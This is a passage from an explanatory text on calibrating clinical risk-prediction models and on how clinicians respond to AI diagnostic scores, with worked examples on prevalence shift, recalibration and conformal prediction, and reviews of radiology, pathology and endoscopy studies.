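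### Too high or too extreme

Two further numbers describe the direction of the error. Both use the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the raw output z that the logistic function turns into a probability. Researchers fit this equation to the scores and the actual outcomes:

logit(actual probability) = α + β × logit(score)

The calibration slope, β, shows whether the scores are too spread out. It should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that high scores are too high and low scores are too low. If α were 0 and β were 0.63, a score of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of 80%, and a score of 10% would correspond to 20%. Overfitting is a common cause. A model that is too complex for its training data learns the noise in that data, and its scores on new patients are too extreme.

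The calibration intercept, α, shows whether scores are too high or too low overall. Researchers usually estimate it with β fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk.

ADNEX underestimated the risk of malignancy when researchers tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. Van Calster and colleagues report a good AUROC (0.91) and a slope of 0.93, which is close enough to the ideal of 1. But the intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Adding 0.81 to the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.25, so a woman who scored 10% had an actual probability of around 20%. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for the more extensive surgery, so an error of that size could change which operation a woman has.

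A model with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still be miscalibrated, because its calibration curve can bend away from the diagonal and back. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) treat the reliability diagram, with confidence intervals, as the main tool for assessing calibration.

### When the disease is rarer

A model can lose its calibration without any change to the software. Suppose a hospital develops a model that is well calibrated for its own patients, 20% of whom have a disease. A clinic where 5% of patients have the disease then starts using the model, and a patient there scores 70%. If findings have the same distribution in both places among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p.

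1. A score of 70% is odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33.
2. At the hospital, the odds of disease before anyone looked at the findings were 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
3. The patient's findings therefore multiplied the odds by 2.33 / 0.25 = 9.33. This multiplier is called the likelihood ratio, and under the assumption above it is the same at the clinic.
4. At the clinic, the odds before the findings are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526.
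5. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives 9.33 × 0.0526 = 0.491.
6. Odds of 0.491 are a probability of 0.491 / 1.491, or about 33%.

The shortcut is to divide the odds for every patient by 0.25 / 0.0526, or 4.75.

| Score on the screen | Actual probability at the clinic |
|---|---|
| 90% | 65% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC would be the same at the clinic as at the hospital, and a local test that reported only the AUROC would miss the problem. The error can also change the diagnosis. Many image classifiers report whichever answer has the highest score. At 70% they report "disease", but at 33% they should report "no disease". *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that this rule depends on calibrated scores and is therefore highly sensitive to changes in prevalence.

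Changes in disease prevalence are common. University hospitals may see more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do, and some diseases vary with the season. Developers also often train models on collections in which disease is far more common than in ordinary practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, describes prevalence shift as a distinct problem that developers' usual methods do not handle well enough.

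The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on data from 18 centres, where 31% of patients had the disease. Researchers then tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model's scores there were too high. The intercept was −1.04, which means the odds needed multiplying by about 0.35. The slope was 0.63, so the scores were also too extreme. The calculation above would have made them worse by multiplying the odds by about 1.75, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck. Patients there must have differed in ways that the change in prevalence doesn't capture.

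### Right on average, wrong for a group

A model can be well calibrated across all its patients but badly calibrated for some of them. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, in which the model uses only two scores.

| Group | Score | Patients | Have the condition | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
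| Women | 80% | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Men | 20% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Women | 20% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Of the 50 patients who scored 80%, 40 have the condition, and of the 50 who scored 20%, 10 do, so the reliability diagram for the whole group is perfect. But the scores predict 16 cases among the men, where there are 8, and 34 among the women, where there are 42. If doctors treat everyone who scores above 50%, they treat ten men whose actual risk is 40% and send away ten women whose actual risk is 60%.

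Something similar may have happened at a hospital in northern Israel. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) fitted a model of death in hospital after a stroke to 487 patients, using their age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients and 15.6 among Arab patients, and the actual numbers were 31 and 10. The predicted and actual totals are both 41, but a logistic model of this kind always matches the total in the data used to fit it. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because there were only 41 deaths, each group's result on its own could be due to chance, and the p-value for the difference was .048.

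A program can also have similar AUROCs for different groups without treating them alike. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, tested the program that won a 2020 competition to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. On the competition's 10,982 images, its AUROCs were similar across groups: 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and 0.942 for people under 50 and 0.951 for older people.

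The researchers then trained a second set of models to predict where the program's scores were wrong, using details such as the patient's age and sex. These predictions worked on images held back from training, which means the program was miscalibrated for at least one group. Apart from the score itself, age was the most important factor. The program overestimated risk more than it underestimated it.

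This test shows that the errors exist, but not that they are large. The researchers set its tolerance to zero, so with thousands of images even a trivial error could make the program fail. They also tried the program on 603 images from a New York cancer centre, where its AUROC fell to 0.850 and it failed the calibration test again. Only 22 of those images, including three melanomas, showed type IV skin on a six-point scale from palest to darkest. None showed types V or VI, so the study can't show whether the scores are right for people with dark skin.

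Researchers can miss a group for which a model works poorly because they did not think to check it. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses decision trees to search for groups in which a model performs unusually well or badly. The models it examined, which predict deaths among heart attack patients, had AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.82 and were generally well calibrated overall, but the trees found differences between groups. A search like this will also turn up groups that look bad by chance. The researchers found that requiring at least 50 patients in each group was a practical compromise between missing small groups and reporting noise.

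Some audits find no serious problem. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports a model whose predicted number of events matched the actual number for Black patients, White patients, women and men. The average error for individual scores, measured by the ICI, was small but somewhat higher for Black patients (1.5 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the others). In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026), a model that predicts deaths in intensive care was off by 2.4 points for Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. The researchers flagged both groups as needing recalibration before the model is used.

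Dividing patients into ever smaller groups leads to what statisticians call strong calibration, in which the score is right for every combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues regard this as unachievable in practice in both of their papers. A hospital can check the score in groups with enough patients, but it can't confirm that a score of 70% is right for a particular woman of 71 with a fever and a swollen calf.

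### Repairing the scores

Most repairs adjust the model's scores without changing the model. The developer takes cases that were left out of training, compares their scores with the actual outcomes, and fits a formula that converts the original scores into ones that match those outcomes more closely.

Temperature scaling is the best-known way to correct the confidence scores of neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers. The concern that these models are overconfident largely goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which compared a small network of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on the same collection of everyday pictures. The larger network was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the small one.

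Their explanation is that training rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability. Once a large network gets almost every training example right, it can still improve its training result by raising its confidence, and it does so even when its accuracy on new pictures won't match that confidence. They said they had not proved that this was the cause.

The repair divides every raw output by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns the outputs into percentages:

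pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

A T above 1 brings the percentages closer together. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best value is typically above 1 because these networks are often overconfident. In the earlier example, a model gave Ruth 77% for pneumonia, 17% for heart failure and 6% for a flare of chronic lung disease. With T = 2, these become 57%, 27% and 16%.

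For the 110-layer network, this one number cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. More complicated repairs did not do better, and one that fitted thousands of numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of cases used for the repair. None of the collections were medical, and the networks are now old. But the melanoma program in Dominique and colleagues' study is built from networks of the same general type, and the language models covered earlier were overconfident too.

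Temperature scaling never changes which diagnosis ranks first, so it can't correct a wrong diagnosis. It can't correct for a change in prevalence either. In a model with a yes-or-no answer, a raw output of 0 stays at 0 whatever the temperature, so a score of 50% stays at 50% and no other score can cross it. The patient at the clinic, whose score should have been 33% instead of 70%, would still score above 50%.

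Refitting a model's intercept can correct scores that are consistently too high or too low, because it shifts every logit by the same amount. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (2024) tested a model that helps staff in poorly resourced hospitals decide which children need urgent care. The researchers adjusted only the intercept, based on how often the outcome occurred at the two Kenyan hospitals where they tested the model. This adjustment can't fix scores that are too extreme. The study counted any calibration slope of 0.7 or more as good, which is lenient. With a slope of 0.7 and no other error, a score of 90% would correspond to an actual probability of about 82%.

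Refitting the intercept and slope together, known as logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, deals with both errors. It can also turn an output that was never a probability, such as the Epic sepsis score, into a local estimate of one. But it keeps patients in the same order (as long as the slope is positive), so it cannot improve discrimination, as Van Calster and colleagues stress. A model that confuses heart failure with pneumonia will still confuse them after recalibration, even though its percentages will be better calibrated.

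Refitting also cannot fix errors that differ between groups, because patients with the same score always get the same new score. In the example with 50 men and 50 women, the overall intercept is already 0 and the slope 1, so refitting would change nothing. The developer could refit the formula separately for men and women, but this requires enough patients in each group and a record of each patient's sex.

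Some errors follow a curve that an intercept and a slope can't describe. Isotonic regression, which the emergency admissions study used, replaces the formula with a series of steps that can take any shape as long as they never go down. With few cases, it can fit noise. If the model itself is the problem, the remaining option is to retrain it on local patients. Researchers did this for the coronary model in Innsbruck by re-estimating the weight of every input, and calibration improved. Retraining can also improve discrimination, but it needs far more data than estimating a new intercept does.

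Recalibration can make a model look worse on some measures. When Van Calster and colleagues refitted the intercept and slope of ADNEX, its probabilities improved and sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, but specificity fell, as did overall accuracy, the share of women whom the model classified correctly. Accuracy gives an unnecessary operation and a missed cancer equal weight, which a surgeon would not. All of these repairs assume that future patients will resemble the patients whose data were used, so a hospital has to keep checking the model as its patients change.

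### A set of diagnoses instead of a percentage

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. The system gives a set of diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple version that works with any existing model. With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, it goes like this:

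1. Collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Run the model on each case and note the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. Subtract this from 1 to get the nonconformity score. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 80%, the nonconformity score is 0.20. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the one in position (n + 1) × 0.90, rounded up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
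4. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the model's probability for every diagnosis on its list. The set contains each diagnosis for which the result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%. The version of Ruth's model that included pulmonary embolism gave pneumonia 52%, embolism 32%, heart failure 12% and a lung disease flare 4%. Her set would be pneumonia and embolism, so her doctor would see the clot named as a live possibility. With the version that left embolism off the list, no cut-off could have put it in the set. (Like the softmax function, this method assumes one correct diagnosis for each patient.)

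If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, her nonconformity score for the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. There is therefore a 90 in 100 chance that it falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case her set includes the correct diagnosis. (This assumes there are no ties, which could only raise the chance.) The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, and it holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

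A bad model produces useless sets of possible diagnoses. Even if its probabilities were random, the sets would still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, but only because they were large and arbitrary. A doctor who sees eight of ten possible diagnoses listed has learned very little. Whether clinicians make better decisions with such sets depends on how the software displays them.

The 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the overall rate is still 90%. So it would be a mistake to tell Ruth that her own set has a 90% chance of containing her diagnosis. A guarantee for each patient is generally impossible without further assumptions.

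The 90% rate is also an average over the possible sets of calibration cases. A hospital that happened to collect 99 easy cases would get a cut-off that was too low. With 99 cases, the actual rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a hospital could easily have a rate of 86% or 94% without knowing it. With 1,000 cases, the rate is usually between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest roughly that number.

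A system can miss a rare diagnosis every time and still meet its overall target. If 5% of patients have an embolism, it could leave embolism out of all their sets and still include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients overall. Developers can guard against this by calculating a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, using only past patients who had it. They can do the same for groups such as men and women. Each cut-off then needs its own calibration cases. With fewer than nine cases of a diagnosis, the system can guarantee 90% only by including that diagnosis in every set. With fewer than nine cases from a patient group, it has to include every diagnosis in the set of each patient in that group.

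The same method can put a range around a measurement. *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026) applied it to forecasts of how large a lesion would be on a later CT scan. The researchers checked the ranges separately for lesions in the chest, the abdomen and elsewhere, but treated those results as exploratory because the test included so few patients.

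The guarantee also fails if the new patients come from a different population. If a clinic with 5% prevalence took its cut-off from a hospital with 20%, the clinic's patients would not be interchangeable with the calibration cases, and the sets could contain the right diagnosis more or less often than 90% of the time. With a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, the guarantee would still hold if only prevalence changed, because each cut-off depends only on patients who have that diagnosis. It would fail if patients with the same diagnosis looked different at the clinic, for example because the clinic saw pneumonia cases several days earlier in the illness than the hospital did.

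## What clinicians do when they see a score

A clinician who sees a well-calibrated score still has to combine it with her own judgment about the patient. Probability theory gives a correct way to do this, which is a useful benchmark for what clinicians do. In experiments, they depart from it by following some wrong suggestions and rejecting many right ones, sometimes even when they saw a confidence score that could have helped.

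### Two estimates of the same patient

Suppose 20% of patients who arrive with Ruth's complaints have pneumonia. After examining her, the doctor puts the chance at 60%, and a well-calibrated program gives 80%. The calculation uses odds and likelihood ratios, as did the earlier one for the clinic where the disease was rarer.

1. The base rate of 20% is odds of 0.25.
2. The doctor's 60% is odds of 1.5, so her findings multiplied the odds by 6.
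3. The program's 80% is odds of 4, so its findings multiplied the odds by 16.
4. If the two sets of findings are independent of each other, both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it, both multipliers apply: 0.25 × 6 × 16 = 24.
5. Odds of 24 are a probability of 24/25, or 96%.

The correct probability is higher than either estimate because each is a separate reason to go above 20%. Many people would average the two and say 70%, which is too low.

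But the program may already have used everything the doctor knows. In that case her 60% adds nothing, and the right answer is 80%. Often the program will have used only some of what she knows. Suppose a factor of 3 of the doctor's 6 comes from Ruth's fever, which the program also used, and the remaining factor of 2 comes from something only the doctor noticed. Then the odds are 0.25 × 16 × 2 = 8, a probability of 89%.

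The overlap matters even more when the doctor and the program disagree. If the doctor had put the chance at 5%, the combined answer would be 46% if their evidence was independent, but 80% if the program had used everything she knew. So the right answer depends on which of her facts the program had, and she can't tell that from the percentage alone.

### How radiologists combine them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment that tested how professional radiologists' performance was affected by an AI's predictions and by contextual information about the patient that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. An average can hide gains on some cases and losses on others. A version of the paper dated August 2026 reports the same results.

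The researchers attributed the missing gain to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew.

The worked example shows how these errors interact. Suppose the doctor treats the program's evidence as independent of her own but counts it at half strength, which reduces the program's factor of 16 to its square root, 4. With her 60% and the program's 80%, she arrives at odds of 0.25 × 6 × 4 = 6, or 86%. That is too low if the evidence is independent and too high if it fully overlaps, so the errors partly cancel when she and the program agree. But if her own estimate was 5%, she ends up at 17%, when the right answer is between 46% and 80%. Both errors then keep her too close to her own opinion, in the cases where a second opinion should matter most.

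Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help. That is a strong conclusion from one experiment, but it follows if radiologists fail to benefit from most of what the AI adds.

### A calibrated score that misleads

Even a doctor who makes neither error can go wrong with a calibrated score. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) showed that a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions with such a score because of how it relates to what they already believe.

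In this invented example, a program reads chest X-rays and a doctor has the patients' old X-rays, which the program never sees. Some patients have an old scar that looks like pneumonia. The program gives these patients a high score, but the doctor recognises the scar and doesn't suspect pneumonia.

| Score | Doctor suspicious? | Patients | Have pneumonia | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | 60 | 54 | 90% |
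| 60% | No | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 40% | Yes | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| 40% | No | 50 | 15 | 30% |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients who scored 60%, 60 have pneumonia, and of the 100 who scored 40%, 40 do. Suppose antibiotics are worth giving whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 20%. The doctor correctly treats everyone she suspects. For the rest, she goes by the score and treats only those with the higher one. This is a natural choice but the wrong one, because the 40 patients she treats have an actual pneumonia rate of 15%, while the 50 she sends away have a rate of 30%. Fifteen people with pneumonia go home untreated, compared with six if she had treated the low scorers instead.

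To get this right, she would have to trust the lower score more than the higher one, but only for patients she wasn't worried about. Hardly anyone would guess that, and she could learn it from experience only if she recorded each patient's score, how suspicious she was at the time, and the outcome.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. It means, roughly, that the actual rate of disease should never fall as the score and the doctor's own confidence rise. They prove that a score has this property if it is calibrated separately at each level of the doctor's confidence. This is the same idea as checking calibration separately for men and women, except that the groups are patients the doctor suspects have the disease and patients she doesn't. To check this, a developer would need a record of what doctors thought before they saw the score, which an ordinary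 calibration test doesn't require.

The evidence that this matters in practice is weaker than the theory. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez used data from four tasks in which people made yes-or-no decisions with a program's help, and found that they made better decisions in the tasks where the scores were better aligned. But four tasks are very few, and they may also have differed in other ways.

### Low scores and high scores

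In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied how clinicians react to a confidence score. They recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The software was right about 81% of the time.

The clinicians worked through sets of ten images, first on their own and then with the software's suggestion. From the next set on, they also saw its percentage for each of the three answers, and later sets added where the suspected tumour was. The researchers called a score high if the top percentage was at least 90% and low if it was below that. This table compares images with each kind of score to images shown without a score.

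| Outcome | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the software (5-point scale) | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = .023) | +0.10 (p = .169) |
| Agreement with its suggestion (5-point scale) | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = .005) | +0.11 (p = .121) |
| Correct diagnoses | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = .675) | −1.5 points (p = .020) |
| Time per image | | Longer (p = .009) | No clear change (p = .818) |

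When the software's confidence score was low, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to decide. These are sensible reactions, although a change of 0.16 on a five-point scale is small. The abstract also claims that high scores "substantially increased trust", but the table doesn't support this. The increase was smaller than the drop for low scores, and its p-value was .169, so it could easily be due to chance.

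The abstract also claims that high scores led to over-reliance and made clinicians less accurate. This claim rests on the loss of 1.5 points, but the p-values for accuracy look odd. A p-value depends on the size of an effect relative to its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. For trust, agreement and time, the p-values imply nearly identical standard errors for low and high scores, as you would expect when the same people saw both. For accuracy, they imply a standard error of about 21 points for low scores and 0.6 points for high ones, a 32-fold difference.

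Swapping the two p-values for accuracy would make both standard errors close to 4 points. It looks as though two numbers in the preprint's table were swapped, but the table doesn't show which two. If the p-values were swapped, the significant loss of accuracy occurred with low scores, and the claim about over-reliance has no support. If the effect sizes were swapped, the loss did occur with high scores, and it was 8.7 points instead of 1.5. Anyone citing this result should check it against the journal version first.

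Even if the numbers are right, the study's design makes it hard to tell what effect the scores had. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, with suggestions alone before any images with scores, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences. The images that got low scores were also probably harder, and clinicians might have hesitated over them without seeing any number. To isolate the effect of a score, researchers would have to show different clinicians the same image and suggestion with different percentages.

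### Following wrong advice

In a 2023 study that has become a standard reference on automation bias in radiology, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from a simulated AI, and made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), another mammography study, notes that the effect appeared across levels of experience. Still, 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate, and radiologists who worked with such a system for months might well learn to distrust it.

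In a more recent experiment, readers had a confidence score that could have warned them. For *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight French pathologists to grade 115 slides of tissue from the larynx (voice box) for dysplasia, abnormal cells that can turn into cancer. The possible grades were no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Each pathologist graded every slide twice, with and without the software, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The software showed its answer, a confidence percentage, a label of "high" or "low" confidence, and a map of the areas that had influenced its answer.

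The percentage was the gap between the software's two highest probabilities, not the chance that its answer was right. If the software gave one grade 77% and the next 17%, it would show 60%. A low percentage meant that the software rated two grades as about equally likely. The pathologists had a written guide and a video tutorial.

The software helped overall. Pathologists recognised 88.8% of the carcinomas with it and 82.7% without it. They missed the cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings of carcinoma slides, and the software had also missed it in 19 of those 35. All 19 involved the same six slides, which the software had marked as low confidence. On four of the six, pathologists who missed the carcinoma with the software had found it when reading without it.

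So the score's warning was correct, but some readers didn't act on it. The less experienced pathologists tended to accept the software's answer even when it was far off, such as low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia. Specialists made smaller mistakes. One rejected "low-grade dysplasia" and settled on "high-grade", which is still wrong but much less likely to leave a cancer unexamined. This comparison involves only a handful of readings, so it is grounds for concern but not a reliable measurement.

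Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also credit the score with guiding the pathologists, because agreement with the reference diagnoses improved only where the software was confident. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement rose from 0.73 to 0.81 on high-confidence slides but only from 0.52 to 0.53 on low-confidence slides. But confident answers are more likely to be right, so following the software would help more on those slides even if it showed no score. The experiment did not test suggestions without scores, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

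In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, the drop in accuracy after wrong advice came entirely from trainees, the participants who had not finished their medical training. The 21 participants decided whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Trainees made the correct decision 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Participants who had finished training were correct 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. The difference between the groups in how accuracy changed was statistically significant (p = .031), but only ten decisions followed wrong advice, four of them by trainees, and all ten concerned the same two children.

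The notes for one of those children still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not. Of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion, four got the case wrong. Without the software, three of six did. These numbers are too small to show that the suggestion caused errors, but there is no sign that it helped anyone notice the sentence.

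Warning doctors about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In one trial that Sánchez appraised, physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. He says the evidence of harm from over-reliance comes from single studies or weak designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

### Ignoring right advice

Under-reliance on diagnostic software can lead to more missed correct diagnoses than over-reliance, which gets most of the attention. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged each video with and without software that highlighted suspicious areas. The paper breaks down 1,034 decisions by whether the endoscopist was right before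 and after the software's help.

| Endoscopist's answer | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it, right with it | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong without it, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Right without it, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong without it, wrong with it | 154 | 79 |
| Total | 880 | 154 |

The endoscopists were right 69% of the time without the software and 74% with it. The software itself was right in 85% of these decisions, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. They ended up with the wrong answer despite a correct suggestion 165 times, which is 16% of all decisions. The software talked them out of a right answer only 20 times. (Another 79 times, both were wrong from the start, and the software's agreement may have discouraged a second look.)

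The table also shows how well the endoscopists could tell good advice from bad. They switched to the software's answer in 86 of the 240 cases (36%) where they started out wrong and the software was right, and in 20 of the 70 cases (29%) where they started out right and the software was wrong. If they had relied on the software appropriately, the gap between these two figures would be large. The gap is small, so whether they changed their minds depended very little on whether they should have.

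(The abstract gives a different impression, because it states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. The 9% is really 11 of the 122 decisions that changed. Of the 710 answers that started out right, 31 became wrong, which is about 4%.)

The software in this study displayed no confidence score, but its highlighting accidentally hinted at one. Sometimes the highlighting stayed on the screen for more than three seconds, and sometimes it came and went. It was steady in 82% of the cases where endoscopists changed a wrong answer to a right one, but in only 38% of the cases where they changed a right answer to a wrong one. Roser and colleagues suggest that an explicit score might help, but they didn't test this. In interviews, endoscopists often couldn't give a specific reason for ignoring the software and said that it "did not feel right".

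A high confidence score didn't always stop pathologists from overriding a correct diagnosis on the laryngeal slides. In 15 readings, the software correctly identified a carcinoma and the pathologist downgraded it to high-grade dysplasia. The software had reported high confidence in 12 of them. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues found that the pathologists disagreed with the software in 32% of all cases and that only about 30% of these overrides corrected a mistake. But the pathologists did correct all three cases of high-grade dysplasia that the software had wrongly called carcinoma, two of them with high confidence.

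Under-reliance was also common in the autism study, where clinicians went against a correct suggestion in 12 of 32 decisions. Qualified clinicians rejected more of the wrong advice than trainees did, but they also rejected more of the right advice. Experience seems to have made them more sceptical of the software in general rather than better at spotting its errors.

### More certain, but not more accurate

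Software can also change how sure clinicians are without changing what they decide. The clearest example is a study by Cîrlig and colleagues, in which ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging read 112 mammography examinations. They rated each breast on the standard BI-RADS scale, which here ran from 1 (nothing to report) to 5 (probably cancer). Four weeks later they read the same images again, with access to their first answers and to software that rated suspicion as none, low, medium or high.

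The residents' average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 out of 5, and the share of readings with a confidence of 4 or 5 rose from 70% to 81%. Their exact agreement with two expert radiologists hardly changed, going from 46.6% to 47.6% (p = .399). The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings. Of those changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80 took them further away.

In another 325 readings, the clinicians kept the category and changed only their confidence. They gave "trust in AI over initial judgment" as the reason for 83% of these changes and an overlooked finding for 6%. So most changes were responses to the software's output rather than to anything new they had seen in the image.

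An important gap in this study is that the residents never did a second reading without the software. Anyone who sees the same images again, with their first answers in front of them, might feel surer, as the researchers acknowledge. One improvement doesn't show in the overall agreement figure. BI-RADS 4 and 5 are the categories that usually lead to a biopsy, and the residents put 82% of the breasts that the experts had placed there into those categories, up from 72%, with no increase in false alarms. This improvement is measured against the experts' opinion, not biopsy results, and it too might have occurred on a second reading without the software.

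The software influenced the residents mostly when they were unsure. They changed something in 77% of the readings where their initial confidence was 1, but in only 5% of those where it was 5. This is reasonable if a resident's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, but a resident who is often sure and wrong will be least likely to change the readings where she most needs the software's help.

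The kidney and obstetrics study mentioned earlier, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, had a better design. It tested AICare, software that plots a patient's risk over time and lists the factors behind it. Participants judged five cases with AICare and five without, and some began with the software while others began without it. Their confidence rose from 3.29 out of 5 without AICare to 3.71 with it (p = .018).

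The researchers could compare accuracy for only 8 of the 16 participants, who each judged in five cases whether a dialysis patient would die within a year. Their accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (p = .619), which is a change from 25 to 29 correct decisions out of 40. The five senior clinicians improved from 14 to 20 correct out of 25, while the three juniors dropped from 11 to 9 out of 15. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the study can't show whether the extra confidence was deserved.

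Screen recordings from 12 participants suggest why senior and junior clinicians might differ. Seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve and switched between the patient's history and current results far more often than juniors did. It seems that seniors used the software to check an opinion they already had, while juniors relied on it to reach one. Only three of the recorded participants were junior, though, so this is a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

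In the autism study, clinicians' confidence averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, on a scale where 2 meant "very confident". This difference just missed significance. Accuracy was lower with the software (57.1%) than without it (66.7%), but that difference wasn't significant either. The clinicians were no less confident when the software was wrong, but it didn't show them its probabilities, so they couldn't tell how certain it was. Its developers now plan to show this.

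Clinicians can also lose the extra confidence when the software is taken away. The endoscopists saw some of the videos first with the software and then without it. Roser and colleagues report that removing it made the endoscopists less confident but no less accurate. A clinician's confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether diagnostic software is working.

### Accuracy in randomised trials

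Small experiments with deliberately difficult cases are useful for exposing errors, but they can't show whether clinicians who use the software diagnose more patients correctly in ordinary practice. Large trials come closer to showing this, and their results are mostly good for tasks in which the software marks something on an image.

The largest trial in Sánchez's review is MASAI, in which Sweden's breast screening programme randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Its sensitivity was 80.5% versus 73.8%, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. The trial tested the whole arrangement, including how it divided the work, so the results don't show how radiologists responded to any particular score.

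Trials of software that points out polyps during a colonoscopy also found gains. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can become cancer) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Much of the gain in the first trial came from small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer.

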